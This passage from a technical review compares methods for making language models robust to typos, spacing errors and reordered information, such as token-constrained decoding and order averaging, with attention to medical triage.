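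Perplexity smoothing replaced important words with alternatives that made the instruction more predictable. This did more harm than leaving the errors alone, because the most predictable wording is often not what the writer meant.

These results show that a model can often repair spelling, but Agrawal and colleagues searched for the edits that did the most damage, so their test is closer to an attack than to ordinary typing. They also changed only the instruction, excluding its stop words. A cleaned instruction can be reused for thousands of texts, whereas cleaning untidy patient messages would require an extra model call for each one.

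In a medical message, the cleaner could also introduce an error. "Hypetension" is one letter away from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure). A doctor who saw the misspelling might check which was meant, but a model can't detect the ambiguity from the cleaned text alone. Keeping the original text beside the corrected version would reduce this risk.

An ordinary program can delete padding and runs of spaces the same way every time, so this step doesn't need a language model. The program has to leave code and tables alone, because spaces can carry meaning there.

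### Restricting the possible answers

*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that leaves the input unchanged and limits what the model can write. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested it on small Llama and Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions with spacing errors, such as an extra space after "Answer:".

1. The user lists the permitted tokens, such as the letters A to E.
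2. At each step, the method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every other token.
3. It adds up each token's adjusted scores over the steps and chooses the token with the highest total.

The method also divides all the scores by a temperature setting, but this can't affect the choice because it leaves their order unchanged.

On CommonsenseQA, the spacing errors lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.1% to 34.3%. Adding the token limit and a line in the prompt listing the possible answers raised it to 56.1%. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to zero, and the same two changes brought it back to just over 40%. The added line did little without the token limit.

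Gemma scored zero on questions with five options, which is well below chance, so it can't simply have forgotten the answers. It must have written something other than a bare letter, which Yao and colleagues' exact-match marking counted as wrong. The effect of the penalty supports this explanation. Gemma's accuracy rose sharply only when the penalty reached 1, the level at which no forbidden token can outscore a permitted one, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0.8, a forbidden token with a probability of 0.99 would still beat a letter with 0.01. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from forcing the reply into a form that the marking program accepts, although Yao and colleagues describe the method as a curb on overconfident outputs.

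The method is still useful for software that needs a single letter, but it can't help with written advice, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. It also hides some failures, because it forces a choice of option even when the model would otherwise have output a clarifying question.

### Fixed and averaged orders

Cleaning a text does not correct its order, so the simplest remedy for reordered information is to put every case into one standard order before the model reads it, such as history, examination, laboratory results and imaging. Any rearrangement of those blocks then produces the same prompt, so only run-to-run variation can change the answer. This method takes one model call and works with any service.

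A fixed order makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Hager and colleagues found that the best order varied by disease, so the standard order could be a poor one for some patients. A patient's own message may also lack clear blocks, and a program that reorders its sentences could change their meaning.

The alternative is to treat every order as another template and average the results. For k blocks,

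score(y) = (1/k!) × sum over all orders of P(y | blocks in that order)

Summing over every possible order removes the effect of the starting order, because the sum always includes the same prompts. Each order requires one model call. With the history fixed and three blocks after it, as in Hager and colleagues' experiment, there are six orders. Five blocks have 120 orders, and the 12 rules in Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles have about 479 million.

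Testing a random sample of orders takes fewer model calls than testing every order, but two samples can give different answers. Another compromise is to rotate the blocks, so that ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. With k blocks, k calls put each block in every position once, which is enough to remove a preference for a certain position. Swapping two neighbouring blocks can still change the result. Zhou and colleagues mention a related method for multiple-choice questions, which reorders the options to estimate and remove a model's preference for particular positions.

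Averaging across information orders works when a model makes different mistakes in different orders. If it favours the wrong disease in all six orders, the average will no longer depend on the order but will still be wrong.

### Attention without order

It is also possible to make the model itself indifferent to the order of the blocks. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order enters through the position of each token and the rule that tokens can draw only on earlier ones. A developer can remove both influences for chosen blocks:

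1. Start the position numbers at the same value in every block.
2. Stop the blocks from attending to one another.
3. Let the question after the blocks attend to all of them, as if each were equally far away.

Words within a block keep their order. The order of the blocks themselves no longer matters, so one model call gives the same result for any arrangement of them, apart from small rounding differences.

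The main drawback is that the model can't use one block to interpret another until it reaches the question. This could be serious, since Ok and Lee's models lost much of their accuracy when the answer options could not attend to the passage, even though later tokens could still draw on both. Letting all the blocks attend to one another in both directions would avoid this, but a model trained to read from left to right would probably need further training to use it well. Either change requires access to the model's code and parameters. Repeating the facts in the prompt is a simpler but partial remedy. The second copy can draw on all of the first, but the order can still affect the answer.

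Developers should make a model indifferent to order only for blocks of text that they know to be interchangeable, because order sometimes carries information. If a patient's history mentions a fever and an antibiotic without dates, for example, their order may show which came first. Laboratory and imaging reports from the same day may be interchangeable, but the sentences of a patient's history usually aren't.

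### Choosing a method

| Perturbation | Most suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separators, capitals, option numbering | Batch calibration for fixed labels, voting for other short answers | Uneven labels, or several times the cost |
| Typing errors | Self-cleaning | Wrong guess at an important word |
| Padding and extra spaces | Deletion by an ordinary program | Loss of meaningful layout in code or tables |
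| Missing stop words or punctuation | None with good evidence | Invented relations between facts |
| Shuffled premises | Chain of thought | Long replies and remaining errors on long problems |
| Reordered blocks in a record | Fixed order, or averaging if there are few blocks | A steady but wrong diagnosis |

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from general text. Seleznyov and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues, and Sadrieh and Štefánik did not test their methods on patient records or messages. Yao and colleagues used questions from MMLU, some of which cover medicine, but those are multiple-choice exam questions. Hager and colleagues tested each of the six orders of a record separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would improve the diagnoses.

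Methods that work on general text may not work for medical advice. Emergencies are rare, and batch calibration raises the scores of rare labels, so it could send many patients to hospital unnecessarily. Cleaning could turn an emotional or hesitant message into neutral prose and might remove signs that the patient is really unsure about a symptom. If the model advises staying at home for three versions of a message and going to hospital for two, voting returns only the advice to stay at home, even though the disagreement would be a good reason to ask the patient another question or refer the case to a clinician.
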